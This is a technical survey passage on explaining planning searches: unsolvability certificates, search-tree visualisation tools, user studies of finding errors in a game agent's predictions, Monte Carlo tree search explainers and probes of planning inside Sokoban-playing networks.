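Constraint solvers can also help explain a failure. A planner can turn the question "is there a plan of at most n actions?" into a list of constraints. If they cannot all hold, the solver can look for a minimal unsatisfiable core, which is a set of constraints that cannot all hold together but could if any one were removed. A core resembles the minimal sets of conflicting goals that Fouilhé and colleagues use, but it can include any part of the model. It covers only plans of up to n actions, which is enough for the disk because no plan there can delete more than 20 files.

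In a simple version of the disk problem, the core contains the initial disk use, the goal, the three files that must stay and the sizes of the 20 small files. It leaves out irrelevant facts, such as who owns the log, but still contains 25 constraints, because the goal might be reachable if any one of the small files were larger. A core can only select from the constraints already in the model, so it can't replace the 20 sizes with their total, as an abstraction can.

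Researchers have developed step-wise explanations for constraint problems such as logic puzzles. These explanations divide the reasoning into small steps, each of which uses a few constraints and the results of earlier steps. For the disk, the first step could be that deleting file 1 brings use no lower than 94.75. The next would be that deleting file 2 as well brings it no lower than 94.5, and so on down to 90. Each step is easier to follow than the whole core, but the explanation needs 20 steps.

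A program can also produce a certificate of unsolvability, though Sreedharan and colleagues point out that such certificates are designed for other programs to check rather than for people. One kind of certificate describes a set of states that includes the initial state, includes no state that meets the goal, and has no action leading out of it. Every plan starts in the initial state, so it stays inside the set and never reaches the goal.

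For the disk, the certificate could list all 1,048,576 states. A computer could check the list quickly, but a person reading one state per second would need twelve days. The same set has a one-line description: disk use equals 90 plus the space taken up by the remaining small files. This is true at the start, when the files take up 5 units, and each deletion lowers both sides by 0.25. The remaining files can't take up less than zero units, so disk use can't fall below 90.

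A certificate can therefore be readable, but a program can check it whether or not it is. For an abstraction, a program could check the three conditions for every action while the administrator reads only the summary. She would then have to trust the checker, but not the program that wrote the summary.

### When no short summary exists

Some long plans have short descriptions. Bäckström and Jonsson (2012), in *Algorithms and Limits for Compact Plan Representations*, give the example of a binary counter, where action aᵢ switches bit i from 0 to 1 and resets all the lower bits. Counting from 0 to 7 takes the actions a₁, a₂, a₁, a₃, a₁, a₂, a₁. Macros, which are named sequences of actions, can describe this plan compactly:

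- M₁ = a₁
- M₂ = M₁, a₂, M₁
- M₃ = M₂, a₃, M₂

With 20 bits, the plan has 1,048,575 actions, but the macros describe it in 20 lines.

Most plans don't have such a regular structure. Bäckström and Jonsson change the counter so that every step also sets an extra bit, which can be either 0 or 1. A 10-bit counter then has 2¹⁰²³ possible plans, each with 1,023 actions. There are fewer than 2¹⁰⁰¹ descriptions of up to 1,000 bits, so fewer than one in four million of these plans can have a description that short. As the counter grows, the share of plans with a compact description approaches zero.

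A planner can sometimes choose a plan that is easy to describe, such as one that always sets the extra bit to 0. But Bäckström and Jonsson prove that no algorithm can give quick access to the actions of some plan for every solvable problem unless P = NP, which most computer scientists doubt. Their proof turns a logical formula into a planning problem. The first action of any plan indicates whether some choice of values makes the formula true, and the remaining actions can reach the goal only if that indication is correct. A plan always exists, so an algorithm that could quickly find its first action could also quickly decide whether any formula can be made true, which would imply P = NP.

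A summary of a failed subtree is easier to write because it doesn't have to reproduce any of the branches, but some failed searches probably can't be explained by any short, easily checked summary. Deciding whether a STRIPS problem has a plan is PSPACE-complete, which makes it one of the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory. If every unsolvable STRIPS problem had a short proof that a program could check quickly, PSPACE would equal NP, which few researchers expect.

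The disk problem is harder to summarise if the 20 files have irregular sizes and the planner must choose a set that exactly fills a backup tape. If no set has the right total, there may be no simple reason. Suppose any five files are too small to fill the tape and any 15 are too large. Those two facts explain why all sets with at most five or at least 15 files fail, but these account for only 43,400 sets and leave 1,005,176 unexplained.

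## Showing people the search tree

When a failed search has no short explanation, people can still inspect the search tree if a program draws it readably. A drawing can also help when the planner finds a plan, because it shows the alternatives the planner didn't choose. But a tree with a million nodes doesn't fit on a screen, so the program has to hide most of it.

### Drawing the trees of constraint solvers

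Many of the techniques for drawing large trees come from constraint programming. A person describes a problem as a set of variables and constraints, and a program called a constraint solver looks for values that satisfy all the constraints. The solver first removes values that the constraints rule out, a step called propagation. When it can't remove any more, it makes a guess, such as "Alice stands in position 1", and explores the problem both with and without that guess. Each guess adds a branching point to the search tree.

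*Oz Explorer* (Schulte, 1997) describes an early program for drawing these trees. In its example, five people posing for a photo have eight wishes about who stands next to whom, and the solver looks for the order that grants the most. The first tree had 72 branching points, 3 solutions and 70 dead ends. The drawing suggested that the guesses led to little propagation, so Schulte had the solver start with the variables that affected the most constraints. This cut the tree from 145 nodes to 109. He then inspected nodes on the right-hand side of the tree and found that the solver was trying mirror images of orders it had already considered. Fixing the relative order of two people cut the tree to 55 nodes.

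Oz Explorer could replace every subtree that contained no solution with a small triangle, and so can its successor Gist, part of the constraint solver Gecode. Gist draws solutions as diamonds, dead ends as squares and branching points as circles. A white circle is a branch that the solver hasn't visited yet, as Tack (2009) confirmed in *Meaning of red triangle and white circle in Gist*. The Gecode reference manual (2018) lists a setting that collapses failed subtrees automatically, and MiniZinc's *CP-Profiler*, a current tool of the same kind, collapses them by default.

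### What collapsing hides

A triangle doesn't show why the search failed. If the planner may delete only the 20 small files from the earlier example, no branch reaches the goal, so the whole tree becomes one triangle and the administrator learns only that no plan exists. Schulte would probably have missed the mirror images if he had looked only at the collapsed tree, because they were in a part without solutions.

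Collapsing does not help with the original problem, in which the planner may delete the thesis, the log or the cache. Every branch of that tree reaches the goal, so the drawing would have five diamonds. Three of the diamonds stand for plans that delete the thesis, but they look the same as the other two.

A triangle also hides how much searching took place inside it. *Visual search tree profiling* (Shishmarev, Mears and colleagues, 2015) describes a tool built on Gist that lets the user choose a number N and collapses only subtrees with fewer than N nodes. A large failed subtree then appears as many triangles instead of one, and each triangle's size depends on how many nodes it contains. In the paper's example, with N set to 1,000, the user can see at a glance which subtree took most of the work. CP-Profiler has a similar view that draws collapsed subtrees as lanterns, with longer lanterns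 for subtrees that contain more nodes.

Other drawings leave out the lines between nodes. A pixel tree shows each node as a dot, with time running from left to right and depth from top to bottom, and marks each solution with a vertical line. It can display millions of nodes and shows when the solver found solutions and where it got stuck, but it makes a node's ancestors harder to trace. An icicle tree places each node directly above its children, so ancestors are easy to find. To fit a large tree on the screen, CP-Profiler cuts off the lowest nodes and colours a remaining node green if a solution lies somewhere below it. In the disk example, "delete the log" would be green whether the plan went on to delete the cache or the thesis.

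### Grouping subtrees and comparing searches

A solver can waste time searching essentially the same subtree again and again. The profiler built by Shishmarev and colleagues looks for this repetition by grouping subtrees whose outlines match. A subtree's outline consists of the positions of the leftmost and rightmost nodes at each level. The comparison is fast because it ignores the nodes in between and the guesses that led to them.

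Their example is a scheduling puzzle in which golfers play in small groups over several rounds, and no two golfers may share a group more than once. The profiler found a large set of subtrees with the same outline. The guesses leading to them differed only in the order of the groups within a round, which doesn't affect who plays with whom. The researchers added a constraint that fixed this order. A user can check such a change by bookmarking one of the repeated subtrees and following the same path in the new tree to see whether the subtree is still there.

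The outline only suggests where to look, because subtrees with the same outline may have nothing else in common. In the disk example, deleting either the log or the cache first leaves two possible next deletions, so the two subtrees have the same outline. Each contains one plan that keeps the thesis and one that deletes it. An administrator who opened one branch and assumed the rest were similar could easily draw the wrong conclusion.

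The profiler can also merge the trees of two searches, starting from the root, drawing the shared part once and marking each place where they differ. Shishmarev and colleagues used this on a number puzzle where adding variables and constraints had reduced the dead ends from 1,483,831 to 13,341. They wanted to know whether the expanded model had improved the solver's propagation or its guesses. When they made the solver repeat the original guesses in the expanded model, it reached only 11,528 dead ends, so stronger propagation explained the improvement. The expanded model's own guesses were slightly worse, and the merged tree showed where the two sets of guesses differed. A planner could answer a contrastive question the same way, by merging the search for the original problem with the search that includes the person's constraint.

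Some solvers learn during the search by recording the reason for a dead end as a new constraint, called a no-good, and using it to skip other branches that would fail for the same reason. MiniZinc's profiler measures how useful each no-good was by comparing the search with one that makes the same choices without learning. Where the learning solver reaches a single dead end and the other explores a subtree of n nodes, the profiler attributes the reduction to the no-goods involved.

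A no-good can summarise a failed subtree well. In the disk example, a solver could record that the thesis and the log can't both stay, which rules out every branch where they do. A real solver's no-goods are often lists of conditions on its internal variables, so somebody would have to translate them.

Drawing a large tree takes little time. On a puzzle whose search tree had 5.4 million nodes, Shishmarev and colleagues' profiler increased the running time from 56.0 to 71.9 seconds. But they designed it for programmers who want to make a solver faster, and did not test how well people understood the drawings. Someone checking a plan for harm has to read the states in the tree as well as its shape.

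### A game-playing agent with a readable tree

In *Identifying Reasoning Flaws in Planning-Based RL Using Tree Explanations*, Lam, Lin and colleagues at Oregon State University (2021) examined an agent that plays Tug of War, a game they built with software from the strategy game StarCraft 2. They wrote that they had found no earlier systematic study of search trees as explanations.

The game has two lanes, and each of the two players has a base at their end of each lane. Every 30 seconds, a player can spend money on buildings in one lane, and each building then produces one soldier per round. The soldiers march towards the enemy's base and fight whatever they meet. They are marines, immortals or banelings, and each type beats one of the others, as in rock-paper-scissors. A player wins by destroying either enemy base. If all the bases survive 40 rounds, the player with the weakest base loses.

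The agent learned to play by competing against earlier versions of itself. It uses one learned function to rank purchases, another to predict the next state and a third to estimate the chance of winning. At each decision, it searches as follows:

1. It ranks its possible purchases, of which there may be tens of thousands, and keeps the best 20.
2. It pairs each of these with the opponent's 10 most promising purchases and predicts the result of each pair, which gives 200 states.
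3. From each of those states, it considers 5 purchases of its own and 3 of the opponent's, which gives 200 × 15 = 3,000 final states.
4. It estimates the chance of winning from each final state and works backwards to choose a purchase.

The last step uses a rule called minimax, which assumes that the opponent will choose whatever is worst for the agent. If T(s, a, e) is the state predicted when the agent buys a and the opponent buys e in state s, the value of s is

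V(s) = maxₐ minₑ V(T(s, a, e)).

Suppose an agent can buy A or B, and its opponent has two possible replies to each purchase. Depending on the reply, the agent's chance of winning is 0.9 or 0.7 after buying A, and 0.95 or 0.6 after buying B. The opponent's best replies leave the agent with a 0.7 chance after A and 0.6 after B, so the agent buys A.

The principal variation is the path on which both players make their best choices. When a user opens the tree, the interface shows only this path, which contains 3 of the 3,201 states. The user can then add the next-best purchase at any point or extend a path to its full depth. In the disk example, which has no opponent, the principal variation would be "delete the thesis", and the owner would have to expand the tree to see that deleting the log and the cache was an alternative.

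Even the fully expanded tree omits every purchase that the agent dropped in the first step, including any good ones that the ranking function undervalued. The states are also simplified. They include the number of soldiers in each of a lane's four sections, but not the soldiers' exact positions or health.

### Where the experts looked and what they found

Three of the system's main developers and two of its chief designers searched the trees together for errors, over several sessions totalling about four hours. They started with 13 games the agent had lost, expecting that mistakes had contributed to the losses. Early decisions were not worth studying, because almost every purchase had the same estimated chance of winning. The team therefore concentrated on decisions just before that estimate suddenly fell and on decisions where it varied sharply between purchases.

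The paper describes five examples of what they found:

| Prediction in the tree | What is wrong with it |
|---|---|
| A damaged base has more health at decision 40 than at decision 39 | Bases cannot regain health |
| Two purchases in the top lane lead to different numbers of marines in the bottom lane | A purchase in one lane cannot affect the other |
| The opponent has two immortals in the bottom lane | It has no building that produces them |
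| The agent's base has almost no health left at decision 26, but the agent may still win at decision 27 | The game would already be over |
| Two similar series of purchases lead to similar states, but one is expected to win in the top lane and the other in the bottom lane | The small differences between them do not explain this |

The first four are impossible under the rules of the game, while the last conflicts only with common sense. Showing the predicted states let the experts recognise all of them without working out whether the agent had chosen the best purchase. Likewise, an administrator who knows that a program has the log open might notice the figure of 91 after "delete the log", which the plan alone wouldn't include.

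Lam and colleagues suggest that the agent misjudged weak bases because it was usually winning by the end of training and had rarely seen its own bases close to destruction.

The team also wrote a script to search every tree from six lost games for bases regaining health. In four of the six, the agent predicted such a recovery, sometimes of more than 10%, shortly before it lost. The script did not cover games the agent won, so the same error might be just as common before a victory.

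This group found several serious errors in four hours, but they had built the agent and knew which parts of it were likely to fail. Nobody knew how many errors they missed, because there was no complete list.

### Reviewing decisions step by step

The same laboratory tested whether people without training in AI could find such errors. *Keeping It “Organized and Logical”* (Mai, Khanna and colleagues, 2020) had adapted the after-action review, which the US Army uses to assess soldiers' decisions. In the adapted method, called After-Action Review for AI, a person considers what the agent was supposed to do, describes what it did and suggests why. In later studies by Dodge, Khanna and colleagues, participants used explanations based on the agent's predictions to show that some of those predictions were false.

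In *Finding AI's Faults with AAR/AI*, Khanna, Dodge and colleagues (2022) ran a controlled comparison with 65 people who had played strategy games but never taken a course in AI. All of them watched a game that the agent lost and looked for problems in the search trees for two of its decisions. The researchers chose these decisions because the trees contained ten known errors, five in each.

Both groups saw the same trees. For each problem they found, people in the review group also had to describe what was wrong, explain why it might have happened and suggest a change. They had to finish one row of the tree before starting another, and they could label the problems. The other group could move around the tree freely.

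| | With the review | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 33 | 32 |
| Average number of problems reported | 13.2 | 6.3 |
| Average score for finding the ten errors | 23.3% | 8.0% |
| Average precision of the reports | 17.9% | 11.6% |

Participants received credit for locating an error and for describing it. Precision is this credit divided by the number of reports, so reporting the same error twice lowers it. A report could also describe a real problem that was not among the ten, so low precision doesn't necessarily mean most reports were wrong.

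The difference in scores was large and statistically significant, but the difference in precision was only just significant (p = 0.046). Khanna and colleagues write that people using the review were almost six times as likely to find any particular error. That figure is a ratio of odds, where the odds are the chance of finding an error divided by the chance of missing it. People using the review scored about three times as high on average.

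The review group also spent significantly more time on the trees, so some of the improvement may have come from looking longer. However, the review may help partly by making people look longer.

Even with the review, people missed more than three-quarters of the errors. The task was also easier than real inspection. The researchers had already chosen the decisions to inspect, showed only 5 of the 20 purchases at each one, and cut the tree down to parts that included all ten errors. They also exaggerated some errors that pilot participants had rarely noticed. But sessions lasted only two hours, which Khanna and colleagues think was too short, and nobody told the participants exactly what counted as an error.

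Participants who used labels about the game, AI or counting tended to score higher. One wrote that there should have been nine marines but the tree showed only six. These are correlations, so people who were already good at finding errors may have chosen more informative labels.

### Helping people choose a decision

In a real investigation, nobody knows in advance which decisions contain errors. *Why did my AI agent lose?* (Tabatabai, Ruangrotsakun and colleagues, 2021) extends the review to help users choose which decisions to inspect. The tool begins with a timeline of the whole game, including base health, the number of soldiers in each lane and the estimated chances of winning. The user picks a decision from the timeline, predicts what the agent should do, watches what it did and only then opens the tree. Most purchases appear as a single expandable sentence giving the chance of winning.

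The paper demonstrates the tool with an invented user, Jane, and a real game that the agent lost. Jane sees that the health of the agent's bottom base starts to fall at decision 13. Working backwards, she finds that the opponent bought nine marine buildings for the bottom lane at decision 11, although the agent had predicted a single immortal building. At decision 12, the agent bought soldiers for the top lane and left the bottom one exposed. The tree shows that the agent gave almost every purchase a 98% or 99% chance of winning, so it had apparently underestimated the threat.

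Jane then looks at decision 13, where the estimated chances of winning vary widely. Two purchases differ by only one marine building, but the estimate is 98.7% for one and 0.5% for the other.

Comparing predictions with what happened, as execution monitors do, can reveal errors that look reasonable in the tree. Buying one immortal building would have been a legal move, so checking it against the rules of the game would not have exposed that mistake. But the comparison covers only the branch that the players followed.

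Tabatabai and colleagues wrote the scenario of Jane's investigation themselves, so it shows how someone could use the tool but doesn't test how well people use it. Their timeline would also direct people away from decisions that seemed to go well, such as a decision to delete the thesis.

### Testing one rule across many trees

Most of the errors in the Tug of War trees break a rule that is easy to write down, so a program can look for them. Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Value*, presented a method called CHECKLIST for RL, which they adapted from a way of testing language software. It stores the search trees in a database and lets a person write three kinds of rule:

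- **Rules about one state.** For example, there can be no immortals unless a player has a building that produces them.
- **Rules about a change from one state to the next.** If a transition leads from s to t, a base's health in t cannot be greater than its health in s.
- **Rules about symmetry.** If the program swaps the top and bottom lanes, the predictions should swap too. Testing this requires new predictions for states that never occurred in the game.

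The developers tried the method on one lost game with 29 decisions. Its trees contained 103,520 predicted transitions, or about 3,570 per decision. (The paper gives a maximum of 1,227 per tree, which must be a mistake.)

| Rule | Number of violations | Decisions affected |
|---|---|---|
| The enemy's top base cannot regain health | 26,540 | Almost all after the first two |
| The agent's top base cannot regain health | 2,403 | 5 |
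| The enemy's base stays at full health while the agent has no buildings | 6,311 | The first 5 |
| There are no immortals without a building that produces them | 663 | 3 |
| There are no banelings without a building that produces them | 2 | 1 |

About a quarter of all predicted transitions therefore broke the first rule. A person expanding branches one at a time could have found an example but would not have known how common such errors were. The counts also suggest where to train the agent further. The agent bought banelings more often than immortals, which may be why it made fewer mistakes about banelings.

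Seven graduate students who had studied reinforcement learning then tried the method. After a 30-minute introduction to the game and the software, they wrote 126 rules in the rest of a two-hour session. The researchers judged that 98 of these had to hold, 12 should usually hold and 16 were wrong. More than half of the 110 usable rules concerned causes and effects, such as soldiers appearing without a building or a player winning after losing a base. About two-thirds of the usable rules were new rather than variations on examples the students had seen.

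The 16 wrong rules, roughly one in eight, reflected mistakes about the game, so a violation is not always an error by the agent. A developer who trusted such a rule might retrain the agent and make a correct prediction worse.

The disk planner would pass many tests of this kind. Disk use never rises after a deletion, and the order of the deletions doesn't affect the result. Nobody could test a rule about open files, because the planner's states don't record which files are open.

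### Whether a flawed step predicts a bad plan

An error in the tree matters only if correcting it would change the agent's choice. In the earlier example, purchase B had possible outcomes of 0.95 and 0.6, and the agent chose A with a value of 0.7. If the 0.95 should have been 0.2, the agent was still right to choose A despite the large error. If A's 0.7 should have been 0.5, the smaller error made the agent choose the worse purchase.

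Researchers could therefore correct each impossible prediction, run minimax again and count how often the choice changes. Then they could retrain the agent and see whether it wins more games. Neither the 2021 case study nor *Beyond Value* reports such an experiment. The agent in *Beyond Value* won 80% to 90% of its games, so many of its errors may have been harmless. But the violation counts come from a single game, chosen because the agent lost it. Without counts from games it won, it is hard to tell whether impossible predictions make a loss more likely.

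These errors are still worth taking seriously because search tends to choose plans that a faulty model overvalues. An error that makes the agent's own position seem stronger, such as an imaginary recovery of its base, is therefore more likely to affect the decision than a random error. It would be useful to rank violations by how much they raise the value of the chosen action, instead of only counting them.

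A dangerous plan, like the one that deletes the thesis, can also have no flawed steps. A rule that the thesis must always exist would flag 3 of the 8 states in the disk tree, but an administrator who thought of that rule could have put it in the goal before the search began.

The first question of an after-action review might work better here, because answering it means judging the decision rather than the predictions. If the administrator writes down that she expects the planner to delete the log and the cache, a plan that deletes "file 17" will at least surprise her. None of the Tug of War studies tested this, because the agent's goal was to win, which its developers also wanted, so there was no missing goal to discover.

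The studies date from 2020 to 2022, come from one laboratory and use one game, Tug of War. The game has firm rules, which make impossible predictions easy to recognise. Its states consist of things people can name, such as marines and bases, and the agent searches only two decisions ahead. Lam and colleagues acknowledge that their rules cannot be applied to an agent whose states are lists of learned numbers with no known meaning, because a person looking at two such states cannot tell whether a base has regained health.

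## Explaining Monte Carlo tree search and searches run by neural networks

The agent in the Tug of War studies built trees of a fixed shape, two decisions deep. In many other planners, the search determines where the tree grows. The best-known method of this kind is Monte Carlo tree search, which evaluates an action by simulating what might follow it. Researchers have used it to play chess and Go, route buses and plan emergency responses. It suits problems with too many possibilities to examine one by one, and it can return its best answer so far whenever someone interrupts it.

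### The four steps

The search starts with a tree that contains only the current state. It then repeats four steps, often thousands of times:

1. **Selection:** The program moves down the tree from the root, choosing an action at each node, until it reaches a node with an action it has not tried.
2. **Expansion:** It tries that action and adds the resulting state to the tree.
3. **Simulation:** It continues from the new state with random actions until the task ends, then scores the result.
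4. **Backpropagation:** It returns to the root along the same path, adding one visit to each node and updating the average scores.

The usual selection formula comes from a 2006 paper by Levente Kocsis and Csaba Szepesvári. At a node with N visits, the program chooses the action a with the highest value of

Q(a) + c √(ln N / n(a)),

where Q(a) is the average score of the simulations that went through a, n(a) is the number of those simulations, and c is a constant. The first term favours actions that have done well so far. The second favours actions that the program has rarely tried, and a larger c makes it explore more.

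Suppose the planner can delete the thesis, the log or the cache, and a plan scores 1 divided by its number of deletions. Deleting the thesis scores 1. Starting with the log or the cache scores 0.5, because a second deletion must follow. With c = 1, and after one visit to each action, the search continues like this:

| Visits (thesis, log, cache) | Value for thesis | Value for log | Value for cache | Next choice |
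|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1, 1 | 2.05 | 1.55 | 1.55 | Thesis |
| 2, 1, 1 | 1.83 | 1.68 | 1.68 | Thesis |
| 3, 1, 1 | 1.73 | 1.77 | 1.77 | Log |
| 3, 2, 1 | 1.77 | 1.45 | 1.84 | Cache |

After 100 simulations, deleting the thesis has 82 visits and the other two actions have 9 each. The program usually returns the action with the most visits, so it deletes the thesis.

### Why the tree is hard to summarise

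The search spends most of its effort on the actions that look best early on. On a larger problem, it might follow one branch for twenty steps and another for only two. Someone who compares the two branches is then comparing one that the search examined in detail with one that it barely examined.

The scores are also averages over simulations, which include many poor moves. *Towards Explaining Monte-Carlo Tree Search by Using Its Enhancements*, by Kowalski, Winands and colleagues (2025), gives examples from board games where the program could also work out the true result. Scores run from −1 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. In the game Breakthrough, one move had an average score of 0.46, equivalent to winning about 73% of the time, but it led to a forced win. In Connect Four, a move had an average score of 0.2 after five visits, equivalent to a 60% chance of winning, but it was a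 forced loss.

A low score after a few visits is weak evidence that a branch is bad. Suppose only one of the 20 ways to continue after some deletion reaches the goal. Five random simulations would all miss it about 77% of the time, leaving the branch with a score of 0. The search would then rarely visit that branch, although it contains a valid plan. A low score cannot rule out a whole subtree as the proofs from simplified models described earlier can. With unlimited time, Monte Carlo tree search would return to the branch and find the plan, but a real search stops long before that.

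### Explanations from the search's own statistics

Hendrik Baier and Michael Kaisers called for research on "explainable search" in 2020, and a year later they proposed Monte Carlo tree search as a target for it. The simplest explanation would report visit counts and average scores, but these tell most people very little. Kowalski and colleagues point out that programmers have invented many enhancements to make the search stronger, and that these record extra information an explanation could use. None of them requires knowledge of a particular game:

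- **Move averages** record how well a move does in all simulations, whatever the position.
- **Reply averages** do the same for pairs of moves, so they show whether a move is a good answer to the opponent's last one.
- **Rapid value estimates** score a move using every simulation below a node in which someone plays it, even if they play it much later.
- **Score bounds** record the best and worst results that are still possible, so they show when the search has proved a win or a loss.

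In another Breakthrough position, the program chose a move that averaged 0.28 overall, although one alternative averaged 0.50. But as a reply to the opponent's last move, the chosen move averaged 0.72, against 0.48 for the alternative. The explanation can therefore be that this move is usually mediocre but works well here.

The researchers built their explainer into Ludii, a system with more than 1,400 games. Fixed rules pick out the most informative statistics, and templates turn them into sentences. The researchers tested the explainer on example positions rather than on users, and they describe its sentences as repetitive and too technical.

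One of their examples shows how easily such sentences can mislead. In the board game Gomoku, the program rated its chosen move as balanced, with a 54.91% chance of winning. The explanation also described 89 of the 221 available moves as a "highly likely win", and gave one of them an estimated chance of 100%. If 89 moves were almost certain to win, the position would not be balanced. Most of these labels probably come from a few lucky simulations, since the search tried one of the listed alternatives only five times. An explanation should give the number of visits with each estimate, or leave out estimates based on very few.

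### Checking questions on the tree

People often want to know things other than the chance of success, such as whether a passenger will arrive on time. *Enabling MCTS Explainability for Sequential Planning Through Computation Tree Logic* (An, Baier and colleagues, 2024) translates such questions into logic and checks them against the search tree. Its system explains how a planner assigns passengers to shared vehicles.

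Computation tree logic describes what happens along the branches of a tree. A means "on every branch" and E means "on at least one". G means "at every point from now on" and F means "at some point". Two formulas would be useful for the disk:

- AG(the thesis exists) means that the thesis survives whatever the planner does.
- EF(use is below 90 and the thesis exists) means that some plan reaches the goal and keeps the thesis.

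In the complete disk tree, the first formula is false and the second is true. The owner would learn that her thesis is at risk and that the planner has an alternative.

An and colleagues handle three types of question, each with its own template:

1. **Factual questions** ask whether the chosen plan meets some requirement. The program fills in a formula such as AG(arrival time ≤ latest allowed time) and looks for violations in the tree.
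2. **Contrastive questions** ask why the planner did not choose another vehicle. The program first checks whether that vehicle would break a firm rule, such as its capacity, and then whether it would be slower.
3. **Questions about neglected branches** ask for more detail about an alternative. The program runs further simulations from that branch before it answers.

A second set of templates turns the results into text. In one example, a passenger wants to arrive by 5:33 p.m. The answer is that the search simulated about 150 scenarios and the vehicle was late in about 10% of them, by 19 to 27 minutes, because it would make about four other stops first.

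The program checks the formula exactly, but only on the branches that the search sampled. If it finds a branch where the passenger is late, then the model does allow a late arrival. If it finds none, there may still be one among the branches that the search never visited. For E formulas, one example proves the claim, but failing to find one does not disprove it. The 10% also depends partly on which branches the search visited, so it is not simply the probability of a delay.

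The researchers asked 82 people to rate the written explanations against a map and a drawing of the search tree in five scenarios. In every scenario, participants rated the written explanations higher for understandability, satisfaction, completeness and help in judging reliability. Almost 60% of participants knew at least the basics of Monte Carlo tree search, and they also preferred the text to the tree. The study measured people's opinions of the explanations and did not test whether they could spot a bad assignment.

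### Language models that answer from the tree

Templates limit what people can ask, and an expert has to write new ones for each kind of problem. Lu, Bahavarnia and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Template-Free Explainability for Monte Carlo Tree Search*, use a language model instead. Unlike the language models described earlier that explain finished plans, theirs receives statistics from the search itself. The system saves the tree, with its visit counts, average scores and possible outcomes, and answers a question in four stages:

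1. **Question type:** The language model, Llama 3.3, works out what kind of question it is and which state, action or path it concerns.
2. **Evidence check:** A set of rules, with a person involved, determines whether the tree contains enough information for an answer.
3. **Extra search:** If it does not, the planner runs more simulations from the relevant node instead of starting again.
4. **Answer:** The language model receives the question and the relevant statistics, and writes an explanation.

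Lu and colleagues tested this on FrozenLake, a small grid where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. The ice is slippery, so the agent does not always move in the direction it chooses. They wrote 21 questions and paired each with a saved tree.

| Part of the system | Correct |
|---|---|
| Type of question | 18 of 21 |
| State it concerns | 20 of 21 |
| Action it concerns | 15 of 21 |
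| Path it concerns | 19 of 21 |
| Whether the tree has enough evidence | 21 of 21 |
| Answer mentions all the key evidence | 15 of 21 |

The system got the action wrong on six questions, and a fluent answer about the wrong action could be worse than no answer. The perfect score for the evidence check reflects the rules rather than the language model. The researchers did not evaluate the extra search separately, although users most need it for neglected branches. Some counts also differ between their text and their table, such as the number of answers that mentioned the agent's chosen action (15 or 16).

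The last row measures whether an answer mentions the right things, not whether it describes them correctly. In the paper's example, a user asks why the agent chose to move left. The answer gives the risk of moving down as 34.1%, then a few lines later as 78.4%. It gives the risk of moving left as 58.4%. If the first figure were right, moving down would have been safer, which contradicts the answer's claim that the agent rejected it as too risky. The answer also discusses only two of the alternatives and doesn't explain why it omits the rest.

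A program could catch incorrect numbers in the answer by comparing each one with the saved tree. Adding this check would combine the flexibility of a language model with some of the reliability of templates. The check would not catch a misleading choice of numbers, such as an average given without mentioning that it comes from three simulations.

### When a network proposes the moves and judges the positions

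AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that defeated the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016, combined Monte Carlo tree search with neural networks. One network gave each legal move a prior probability, and the search looked first at moves with high priors. Another network estimated the chance of winning from a position. AlphaGo averaged this estimate with the result of a simulated game, and later programs such as AlphaZero dropped the simulations.

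Programs of this type select moves with a formula such as

Q(a) + c · P(a) · √N / (1 + n(a)),

where P(a) is the prior probability. A move that the network considers unlikely can wait a very long time for its first visit. Suppose scores run from 0 to 1, c is 1 and unvisited moves have a score of 0. If the leading move has an average of 0.55, a move with a prior of 0.001 gets its first visit only after about 300,000 simulations. Until then, the tree contains nothing about that move except its prior. An explainer asked about it could run more simulations, but it could not say why the network gave the move such a low probability.

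The same problem affects every position the network rates. Suppose the disk planner uses a learned network that rates the state after "delete the log" at 0.2. The tree shows that this low rating made the planner delete the thesis instead. It does not show whether the network had learned that logs are often open, had learned to prefer fewer deletions, or had made a mistake. In the Tug of War trees, experts could see that two similar states had very different ratings, but not why.

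A person can test what affects the network's rating by changing one detail of a state and having the network rate it again. If the rating jumps when the log is closed, the network evidently takes open files into account. This works only for details in the network's input, and the person has to think of the right ones to change. Programs that don't run simulations also lack some of the statistics that Kowalski and colleagues use, because those come from simulated moves.

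### Plans inside a network

Some systems appear to plan without building a search tree. The clearest evidence comes from networks that play Sokoban, a puzzle in which an agent pushes boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull a box, so pushing one into a corner can make the puzzle unsolvable. In 2019, Arthur Guez and colleagues trained a network on the puzzle by trial and error, without giving it a search procedure or a model of the rules. It played very well and solved more puzzles when it had extra time before its first move.

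Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for plans in the activations of such a network, the numbers it computes as it runs. For every square of the board, each of the network's three layers holds 32 numbers. The researchers trained linear probes, which multiply these numbers by fixed weights and add them up, to predict two things about each square:

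- whether the agent will step onto it later, and from which direction;
- whether the agent will push a box off it later, and in which direction.

A powerful probe might solve the puzzle itself instead of reading the network's solution, but these probes had only 160 weights each, and similar probes given the board instead of the activations did far worse. Drawn as arrows, the predictions usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, with an occasional gap.

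The drawings also showed the plan changing over time. Several routes grew at once, forward from the boxes and backward from the targets. In some puzzles, the network began with an obvious route that was blocked, then replaced it with a longer one that worked. When the researchers made the agent wait five steps, the predictions became more accurate during the wait, as one would expect if the network was improving its plan.

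To check that the network used these plans, Bush and colleagues changed them. They added a probe's weights to the activations, so that the network represented a short route as unused and the start of a longer route as chosen. In the last layer, this made the agent take the longer route in 98.8% of puzzles and push a box along the longer route in 80.6%. Adding random weights of a similar size did so in 27.8% and 4.1%, respectively. In the first layer, changing the box's planned route worked only 56.2% of the time.

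*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, by Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), shows how to read a network's plan without a probe. The network they studied has 96 channels, each holding one number per square. They inspected every channel by hand and found that 59 store parts of the plan. For example, a high number in a "box right" channel means the agent will push a box to the right from that square.

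They also traced how the network builds the plan:

1. The network marks the first few squares of a route next to each box and target.
2. Some of its weights copy these marks to the next square in the same direction, and weaker ones allow a turn.
3. Walls and other obstacles produce negative numbers, which spread back along the route and erase it. This lets the network abandon a dead end, much as a search program backtracks.
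4. If two routes compete for the same box, the stronger one suppresses the other.

Erasing what the 59 plan channels had stored reduced the share of puzzles solved by 57.6%, while erasing what the other 37 channels had stored reduced it by 10.5%. Erasing 37 randomly chosen plan channels still reduced it by 41.3%, so the number of channels erased does not fully explain the difference. The researchers found the main parts of the mechanism in four more networks they trained separately.

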